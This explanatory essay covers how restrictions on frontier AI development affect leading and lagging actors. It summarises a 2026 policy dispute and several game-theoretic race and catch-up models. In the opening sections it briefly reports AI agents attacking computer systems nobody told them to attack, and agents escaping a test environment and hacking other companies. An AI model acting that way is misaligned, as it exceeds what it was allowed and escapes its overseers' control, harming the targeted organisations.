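# How restricting frontier AI development affects leading and lagging actors

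## Leaders, followers and the kinds of restriction

A restriction on frontier AI development is any rule, agreement or voluntary commitment that limits how far or how fast someone may advance the most capable AI systems. The frontier is the highest AI capability anyone has reached at a given time. The leader is the actor with the most capable AI, and followers are the actors behind it. Both can be states or companies, and the usual example today is the United States ahead of China. A restriction can preserve, close or widen the gap between leader and follower. Presidents, company executives and researchers disagree about which to expect, often because they have different restrictions in mind.

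### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set off a public quarrel with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Under his proposal, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

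*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party; otherwise, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei also wanted Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). According to a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026, *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国*), he asked for tighter controls on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who copies them run it).

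Donald Trump responded the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". He said there could be guardrails but gave no specifics, and he thought that winning would itself help with the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). At the end of the month, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

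Officials and state media in Beijing saw the curbs on China as the real purpose of the essay. China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony in AI, Stan reported. The state-backed *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial and warned that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of technology policy, said Amodei contradicts himself by accepting that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while setting out to slow China down in the same essay.

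The two demands are compatible, because if the leader may slow only as far as its lead allows, anything that holds the follower back lets the leader slow for longer. Amodei expected his measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. The last step of his plan is an agreement with China, but it is not obvious why Beijing would sign. He wanted any global slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near term, as 凤凰网 reported. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a partial answer in May when he said the American lead is why Beijing is interested in discussing guardrails, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

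The talk of "pacing" goes back to a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other leading laboratories signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Their reason was that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (letter reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*). Axios (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on,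 whatever the other side does, yet both would prefer that both held back.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) set out the domestic half of his plan. He proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He kept the export controls and called a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

### Whom a restriction binds

Much of this quarrel becomes easier to follow once one asks of each proposal whom it would bind.

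Under unilateral restraint, the leader holds back while the follower continues. OpenAI restrained itself a little in July, when it paused its model training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios. David Sacks, who used to oversee AI policy for Trump, thinks this kind of restraint is enough. He said OpenAI and Anthropic can slow down by themselves if they really believe their models are dangerous.

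A mutual limit binds both leader and follower by agreement. Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Companies can also make such an agreement among themselves. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a pacing framework by mutual agreement.

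Denial is a restriction that one actor imposes on another's access to technology. Chip export controls are the standard example. In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the one it hoped for, nobody slows down voluntarily, and democracies hold a commanding lead because policymakers have tightened controls on advanced chips and disrupted Chinese distillation of American models.

A single rule can belong to two of these classes at once, depending on who counts as an actor. Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree on a common speed limit, which is roughly the second step of Amodei's plan. The limit is mutual among the three companies, but it is unilateral restraint by the United States with respect to China, since no Chinese company has signed. The three might keep their order while all of them lose ground to a laboratory in Beijing. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should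 Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race among the companies. A limit that held everyone in place would therefore benefit Anthropic. This accounts for some of the suspicion about such a limit, though it does not make the limit a bad one.

### What a restriction limits

Restrictions differ just as much in what they restrict. In the table below, "compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models.

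| Limit on | What the bound actor loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New hardware for its data centres | Use the chips it has, rent capacity abroad, improve its methods |
| Training compute | Training runs above a set size | Find better methods for smaller runs, and run finished models on any scale |
| Research methods | Particular techniques, such as distillation from a rival's model | Pursue every other technique with all the compute it can get |
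| Use of AI in AI research | The speed that comes from letting AI systems build their successors | Continue with human researchers and weaker tools |
| Release | Customers and revenue for the new model | Use the model in-house, including for research |

What a rule leaves open, shown in the right-hand column, affects the gap between leader and follower because progress tends to shift there. Restricting release is the clearest case, since a leader can keep using a finished model that it withholds from the public, while its followers cannot distil from a model they cannot query. During a year-long restriction, the best model on sale would stay the same, but the leader might be further ahead by the end.

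Limiting the use of AI in AI research could have the opposite effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists such a limit as the fourth of Amodei's five principles for legislation. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that compute speeds up research more as AI improves, because a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If so, a rule against automated research would most slow the actor with the most compute. By Parrack's figures, the United States leads in compute by about nine to one.

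### How to measure a lead

Two people walk from a hut to a summit through deep snow. The leader sets out at eight and breaks the trail at 2 kilometres an hour. The follower sets out at nine, when the leader is 2 kilometres ahead, and can walk at 4 kilometres an hour by stepping in the leader's footprints.

The raw lead is the time since the leader was at the follower's present position, which is one hour for the two walkers. The catch-up time is the time the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped now. It is only half an hour, because the follower can walk faster in the leader's footprints. The footprints stand for diffusion, the progress that a follower gets from the leader's work. In AI, diffusion happens through publication, imitation, hiring, distillation or theft. If wind fills the footprints and the second walker can manage only 1.5 kilometres an hour, the catch-up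 time rises to 80 minutes, but the raw lead at nine o'clock is still an hour.

To write the same definitions in symbols, let L(t) and F(t) be the capabilities of the leader and follower at time t. The raw lead is t − s, where s is the time when L(s) = F(t). The catch-up time is the u for which F(t + u) = L(t), assuming the leader makes no progress after t.

When someone calls a country "six months ahead", they usually mean the raw lead. A leader considering stopping needs to know the catch-up time, which can be shorter or longer than the raw lead, as the walkers show. The raw lead also grows during a freeze. If both walkers stand still for an hour, it goes from one hour to two, because the leader was at the follower's position two hours ago instead of one. The catch-up time doesn't change as long as the snow stays the same.

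Unlike the example, AI has several paths. Bauschard asks what a country leads in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if one country could attack the other's infrastructure and the other could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. A country's rank on a general leaderboard does not show whether it has that ability. So any figure for a lead applies to one measure, and a restriction might freeze the lead on that measure while the leader on another changes.

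### Two intuitions about stopping

People who think about a slowdown for the first time tend to conclude either that a freeze keeps the leader ahead, because everybody stays where they are, or that a pause lets the follower narrow the gap. The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, expresses the second view, and Trump's reply to Amodei also relies on it.

Both are right about the rule they have in mind. If both walkers stop, the follower stays 2 kilometres behind, but if only the leader stops, the follower catches up in half an hour. Leavy and Trump picture unilateral restraint, in which American companies slow down while Chinese ones carry on. The *Global Times* focuses on denial, which is like confiscating the follower's snowshoes, and so reads the same essay as a plan to keep China behind. Amodei proposed some of each, so his critics have some basis for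 accusing him both of giving the lead away and of locking it in.

Whether a mutual limit freezes the lead depends on its terms. An agreement that forbids any advance from each party's present position does freeze it, but a common ceiling at the leader's present level lets the follower catch up. A shared speed limit slows the leader only if the leader was going faster than the limit. Unilateral restraint doesn't always give up the lead either. Parrack thinks that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall because of its compute. According to Parrack, this could fail if China pools its compute when American companies cannot, if export controls break down, or if the United States misjudges its lead and loses it by accident.

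### What the evidence can settle

The United States and China have never agreed to limit frontier AI development, so there is no direct evidence of how such a limit affects a lead. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how a leader's slowdown affects the gap when diffusion is fast, or how good monitoring must be to deter cheating. They don't test whether those assumptions hold, and a model built on fast diffusion will show fast catching up. Laboratory experiments and simulation games test whether people in similar situations behave as the models assume, though students playing for a few dollars are poor substitutes for heads of government. Measurements of who leads supply numbers that the models lack, but they are taken while both sides are racing. A gap that holds steady under those conditions could still close quickly if one side stopped.

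Historical cases involve real stakes, which experiments lack. Bessent's optimism depends on Beijing being willing to sign a limit that left it behind, and past arms agreements between stronger and weaker powers bear directly on whether it would. In other cases, a leader came under a restriction, or one country cut another off from a technology, as the United States has done to China with advanced chips. Historians can see what happened next in these cases, but they have to argue over what would have happened anyway.

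Technical studies of verification and enforcement examine how to check whether parties keep to a limit and how to respond when they don't. They can show what an inspector could detect and how soon, but not whether a government would let the inspector in. Amodei insists on strict verification in any agreement with China because, if one side secretly continued development, the other would be restraining itself unilaterally without knowing it.

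## Race models: when leaders and followers choose restraint

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races in which competitors sometimes do slow down alone, depending mostly on the gap between them and on what they lose by coming second. Most of these models have only two players and a few parameters, which determine the results, so they are most useful for identifying which assumptions a conclusion about restraint depends on.

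### Patent races

The oldest of these models concern firms racing for a patent. The first firm to make the discovery gets the whole prize, and research costs money whether or not it succeeds. Suppose two firms can work equally fast and one is a step ahead. The follower knows that the leader can match whatever it does and still finish first, so it would lose any money it spent on research. It drops out, and the leader can carry on at its own pace.

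Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions even an arbitrarily small head start has this effect. Harris and Vickers (1985) found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player, and that a rival can affect the winner's behaviour only in the first stage.

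A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader, for example through a lucky discovery. In Harris and Vickers's (1987) *Racing with Uncertainty*, which builds chance into the race, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research once the follower draws level. Tests with human players in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* only partly supported these results, since leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind.

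If AI races work this way, a restriction that lets the follower catch up could make both sides try harder once it ends. But in a patent race, moving faster costs only money. Models of AI races add the risk of a disaster that harms everyone, which gives the players a reason to hold back even when they could win.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's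 success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it just under an s − Δ chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity between teams. The follower won't compete as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which is true when s is no more than Δ/e. So the leader chooses safety Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e. With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

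This is close to Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. In this model, the leader becomes less careful when a restriction shrinks its lead. Denial makes the leader more careful by holding the follower back. Lower enmity also makes the leader more careful, even if its lead stays the same.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so a dangerous winner appears only if both teams are weak. Teams that know each other's capabilities cut corners whenever they are close in capability, which happens more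 often. Private capabilities can be riskier than public ones when enmity is low and skill matters less. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome partly random. Its two states face the same trade-off between safety and performance, but the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where k is the leader's performance advantage and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m = 1 and 88% of the time if m = 10.

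Races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that small advantages determine who wins, because cutting a corner then improves the chance of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. States that can see each other's progress may find that they are far apart and ease off, or that they are close and cut corners to win. In one example with high enmity, openness increases the risk when decisiveness (m) is above 6 and reduces it below that. Inspections under a mutual limit would presumably have the same two effects, since they show each side where the other stands. They could therefore add to the danger if two rivals turned out to be level in a highly decisive race.

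Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm that secrecy can do with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper includes one historical example for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information, but these examples only illustrate the theory and don't test it.

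In a variant of the model, the loser's safety also counts towards the risk, as it would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. Both then take less care, because each state alone loses speed from its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. A leader that slows down on its own can therefore remove only its own share of the danger.

### The follower who might still win

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. In the models so far, a close race is more dangerous, at least when the players can see each other. In the paper's model, two states learn about a technology over time, moving at random from knowledge level 1 to 2 to 3. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is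 less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is safe. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for both states if there is a disaster, with e between 0 and 1.

A follower at level 1 can deploy only one version, which is risky. If it waits until it reaches level 2, it can get the same performance at lower risk. So when enmity is high and the crude version has a decent chance of winning, the follower gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the crude version is poor, the follower waits, and danger rises as it draws level. The authors compare this to a race in which runners far behind give up and those neck and neck don't dare to cheat, but a runner who is somewhat behind can win only by cutting a corner.

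These results hold for certain ranges of the model's other parameters. They also depend on the assumption that the players settle on the least dangerous equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.) Even so, the results weaken the case for keeping a rival just behind, because denial that leaves a hostile follower weak but still able to win might make it the most reckless kind of opponent.

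In the same paper's model, safety research can raise the total risk, because making the technology somewhat safer can lead states to deploy versions they had held back. In one example with enmity at 0.3, the leader and the follower both deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20% the follower holds back, and above 20% the leader does as well.

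### Cheap compute for one side or for both

In these models, nature or luck determines developers' capabilities. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers instead buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. Performance is p = B·Xₚ^β and safety is s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ), where Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute spent on each. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

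If a developer doubles both budgets, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 2, that factor is about 0.71, so more compute makes the developer less safe. With θ at 0.5, it is about 1.19. For identical developers, more expensive compute therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. A price rise for all developers resembles a mutual limit on compute, so such a limit should reduce the danger if extra compute adds more to the difficulty of controlling systems than to developers' ability to control them, and increase it otherwise.

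A small compute subsidy for one developer can raise the chance of disaster by intensifying the competition. A very large one brings that chance close to zero, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend on safety. But this assumes that developers only want to win. A developer that also wanted more capable AI for its own sake would spend part of the subsidy on that.

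Jensen and colleagues also asked which developer to subsidise if one gets more performance out of the same compute and is therefore the likely leader. If θ is high, a subsidy does more good (or less harm) when it goes to the leader, because a wider gap reduces the pressure on the developer most likely to win. At the highest values of θ, it is best to subsidise nobody. If θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the follower, who would otherwise cut corners to keep up. An export control also changes the relative price of compute, but does so by making it more expensive for the follower.

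In this model, subsidizing the more careful developer reliably helps only when that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and when only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developer is just somewhat more careful, the subsidy can backfire because the rival drops its own precautions to stay in the race. The researchers couldn't solve the model on paper, so they used a computer to find the equilibria for many sets of values. These patterns held for all the values they tried, but they haven't been proven to hold in general.

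### When the leader pauses and the follower races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses causes no catastrophe but loses speed. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, so the winner takes everything if W is 1. A catastrophe harms each state by C, which may be greater than 1 because losing control of AI could do more harm than winning does good.

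Four outcomes are possible, depending on C and the capability gap. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" both pausing and both racing are stable; each state would rather they both pause, but will race if it expects the other to. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) in which small advantages matter a lot (σ, their measure of technological uncertainty, is 0.1). For a sense of the gap's scale, a state that pauses while the other races loses 0.15 of capability.

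| Capability gap | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | C below 3.9 | C above 3.9 |

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The follower would win 12% of the time if both states raced, but 38% of the time if it raced while the leader paused. The leader knows this and pauses anyway, because it is still more likely to win and no longer risks causing the catastrophe itself. The follower races because doing so triples its chance of winning. Unilateral restraint can therefore be in a leader's interest even when the leader is certain that the follower will race. Leavy and Trump object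 that it also gives away much of the leader's advantage.

The table also implies that the lowest C at which a joint pause is stable rises with the gap, from 1.6 between equals to 3.9 at a gap of 0.3. A follower that will almost certainly lose under a pause has little to lose by breaking it. Under these assumptions, the larger the lead that a freeze would lock in, the more the follower must fear a catastrophe before it will comply.

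Lower stakes make restraint easier. Between equals, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 halves the C required for a joint pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a W at or near 1. Roussel and colleagues think governments and the public have come to see loss of control as more costly, citing open letters, polls and AI safety summits. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

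A state that "pauses" in the model can still win the race, so pausing in effect means developing AI slowly and with full precautions. A complete halt would leave the leader worse off than this kind of pause. Each state also chooses only once, so a leader that has paused can't switch to racing when it sees the follower racing.

### Pacing between two firms

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the players change their decisions at any time. They start from Amodei's call for pacing and ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without a government forcing them to. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

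Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which stands for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard (its probability per unit of time) stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is greater than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally.

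Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, what a firm does depends on where it stands:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may race to some distance above the safety line. It then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. If it is on the line, it may move along it at speed g while the follower closes in.
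- Firms that are level race if they are below the line, move at speed g if they are on it, and pause if they are moderately above it. If they are very far above it they race, because waiting for safety would take too long.

The leader's restraint uses up its lead. Suppose g is 0.5, the leader is on the safety line at 0.20 and the follower is at 0.10. The leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while the follower moves at 1, so the follower catches up at 0.30 after 0.2 units of time. From then on they advance together. The leader accepts losing its lead because slowing down avoids the risk of disaster and because its profits continue after the follower has caught up.

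Whether firms pace or race depends on which of three ranges the "effective hazard" falls in. This is the constant hazard at which racing from the safety line would cause the same loss as it does under the actual risk.

When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g, so if both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than this gain in growth, avoiding it isn't worth the slower growth, even if both firms pace.

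A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. When the hazard is greater than this, a leader on the safety line gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows. Pacing is then an equilibrium, and racing by both firms is not.

Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. The paper's worked example uses an effective hazard of 0.9, with the leader at 0.20 and the follower at 0.10 as before. If the leader slows down and the rival keeps racing regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races straight away, so it races. Two firms that start level on the safety line would both be better off pacing at this hazard, but each will pace only if it expects the other to pace in response. This is a milder problem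 than the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, because a firm that trusts its rival to pace wants to pace too.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if AI is already far above the safety line, the leader races forever even under the pacing strategy, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to danger for a long time. The equilibrium therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks safety research is years behind.

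Companies have internal models that nobody outside has seen, so Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that each firm can see exactly how capable the other is. They suppose instead that a model becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create risk, only after a lag L. A firm that abandons restraint can race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). Its rival starts racing once it finds out but can no longer close the gap, and the first firm earns extra profits until a disaster occurs.

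Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and is sustainable at any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. In between, firms can sustain it only if the lag is short enough, a result shown for cases where the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. With a discount rate of r = 3, the other values above and a constant hazard, the formula gives a maximum lag of almost zero at a hazard just above 0.5, about 0.2 units of time at 0.7 and about 0.6 at 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but the pattern is that a little secrecy makes restraint unsustainable when the danger is only moderately high.

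The authors suggest placing outside evaluators in companies to shorten the lag, much as Amodei proposed. Restricting release would lengthen the lag unless inspectors could see the unreleased models. This version also makes the doubtful assumption that a hidden model brings neither profit nor danger before its release. Companies already use unreleased models in their own research, where those models could speed up the next generation or cause harm.

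### Pausing from behind

Much of the debate is about whether the leader should slow down first, but there is also an argument that the follower should. If the follower will lose the race anyway, it might as well lose to a leader who has time to be careful. If it stops publicly, the leader can slow down without losing.

The payoffs in Roussel and colleagues can show how this would work in a winner-takes-all race with a gap of 0.2 and C = 1. In the original model both states choose at once, but in this example the follower chooses first. If the follower races, the leader races too, and the follower's expected payoff is −0.05. If the follower pauses, the leader does best to pause as well, and the follower's expected payoff is 0.12. But once the leader has paused, the follower could get 0.26 by racing again, as long as the leader didn't respond. For the pause to last, the leader has to be able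 to see a restart and respond to it, or the follower has to make its pause hard to reverse.

The argument holds only under several other conditions. The follower must have little hope of winning, and it must prefer the leader's safe victory to a disaster. A government that thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as extinction has no reason to make that victory safer. Coming second must also be worth little, because a country that could still defend itself and prosper with the second-best AI would want to keep building. The leader must value safety enough to use the time, and have enough of a lead to start again and still win. Even then, a short pause might not improve safety much if the technical problem is very hard. And if AI progresses in sudden jumps, a follower that seems to have no chance of winning may still have one.

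In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the follower is better off racing. The leader slows down until the follower catches up, so a slower follower would make the leader wait longer and give up more, which makes the leader less willing to slow down at all. The previous argument instead assumes that the leader is still ahead when restraint ends.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another draft, models a deal that gives the follower a better reason to stop. Two states do research that may lead to discoveries, to failures that hurt both, and eventually to a transformative AI that rewards whichever state gets there first. They can make a deal in which the follower does no research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same until the leader wins. If either state breaks the deal, both race. The idea comes from the Nuclear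 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

A leader can persuade a follower to stay out of the race by sharing discoveries, even when offering money would fail. A leader that paid cash would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the follower to threaten it, and the follower, foreseeing this, would refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to re-enter the race. If ordinary AI advances are valuable and the stakes of the final prize are high, the deal works only when the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the follower would rather try to win, and with a lead of three, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

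This is a problem for a plan to widen the lead through denial and then negotiate. In the example, a leader that extended its lead from two discoveries to three would no longer have a reason to make the bargain. Bessent's view that Beijing negotiates because America is ahead addresses only the follower's incentive.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

In models that vary the cost or likelihood of a shared disaster, players generally show more restraint as the danger grows, even if they care only about themselves. In every model with a single prize, players take fewer risks when losing it is less bad, whether this is described as lower enmity or a smaller winner's advantage. Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, has no single prize. If a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits more (a higher β) and the hazard above the safety line is constant, pacing becomes possible at a lower hazard,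 because the two firms gain less by racing together.

Race models give no general result about how the size of the lead affects restraint. In Armstrong's model, a wider lead makes the leader safer, while in Stafford et al.'s model it may provoke the follower. In Roussel et al.'s model, it makes the leader more willing to pause alone and the follower less willing to join. Anyone who argues from "race dynamics" that America's lead must be as large as possible is therefore relying on one particular model, probably one in which the follower gives up when it is far enough behind.

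The pacing equilibrium depends most on whether the stakes are winner-takes-all. A leader can let its rival catch up if both would then keep earning profits. But if the first to build some future system would gain lasting control over the other, letting the rival catch up would reduce the leader's likely win to an even chance, and the leader would have to fear disaster much more to accept that. Amodei and Trump both talk as though the stakes are winner-takes-all, at least between countries.

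All of these models also leave out most of the ways a follower learns from a leader. Unless the leader deliberately shares its discoveries, the follower has to make them independently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms have the same top speed, so after a race at full speed the catch-up time equals the raw lead. If discoveries also spread without deliberate sharing, the follower could catch up sooner.

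## Catch-up models: what happens to a lead when the leader slows

A follower that keeps up mainly by copying will have less and less to copy once the leader stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect and shows that a leader that stops can stay ahead for longer than the lead time it had when it stopped. The model also covers leaders that slow down without stopping, and in it some rules that make the leader's own AI safer make the world more dangerous.

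### The catch-up formula

Suppose the leader stops when it is ahead by a capability gap G₀. After that, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, every month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. When the gap is G, the follower advances by a + δG per month. If diffusion is strong, it accounts for most of the follower's progress at first, but its contribution shrinks as the gap closes, and nearly all the progress near the end comes from the follower's own research.

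Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u is how much the follower gains from diffusion divided by how much it gains from its own research, measured at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower is getting four times as much from the leader's work as from its own.

Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace until then, so both were moving at speed a + δG₀. The raw lead is the gap divided by that speed. Dividing T* by the raw lead leaves a formula that depends only on u:

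T*/raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

The ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is 1 without diffusion and rises as diffusion becomes more important. If the raw lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12, the ratio is 2, which requires a u of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies u/(1 + u), or about 80%, of the follower's progress at the time of the halt. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

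The second walker in the snow caught up in less time than the raw lead because that walker was already gaining on the leader and the footprints helped as much at the end as at the start. AI followers will likewise catch up sooner than Gan's formula implies if they are gaining before the leader stops, or if copying stays easy near the frontier. In the extreme case, a follower steals the leader's model weights and closes the gap almost immediately.

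### Where the year comes from

Gan took the 6- and 12-month figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The group estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months. It also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

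Gan's model uses the year as an input to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion, so it gives no independent support for the year. The required share is 94% if the raw lead is four months and 58% if it is eight months.

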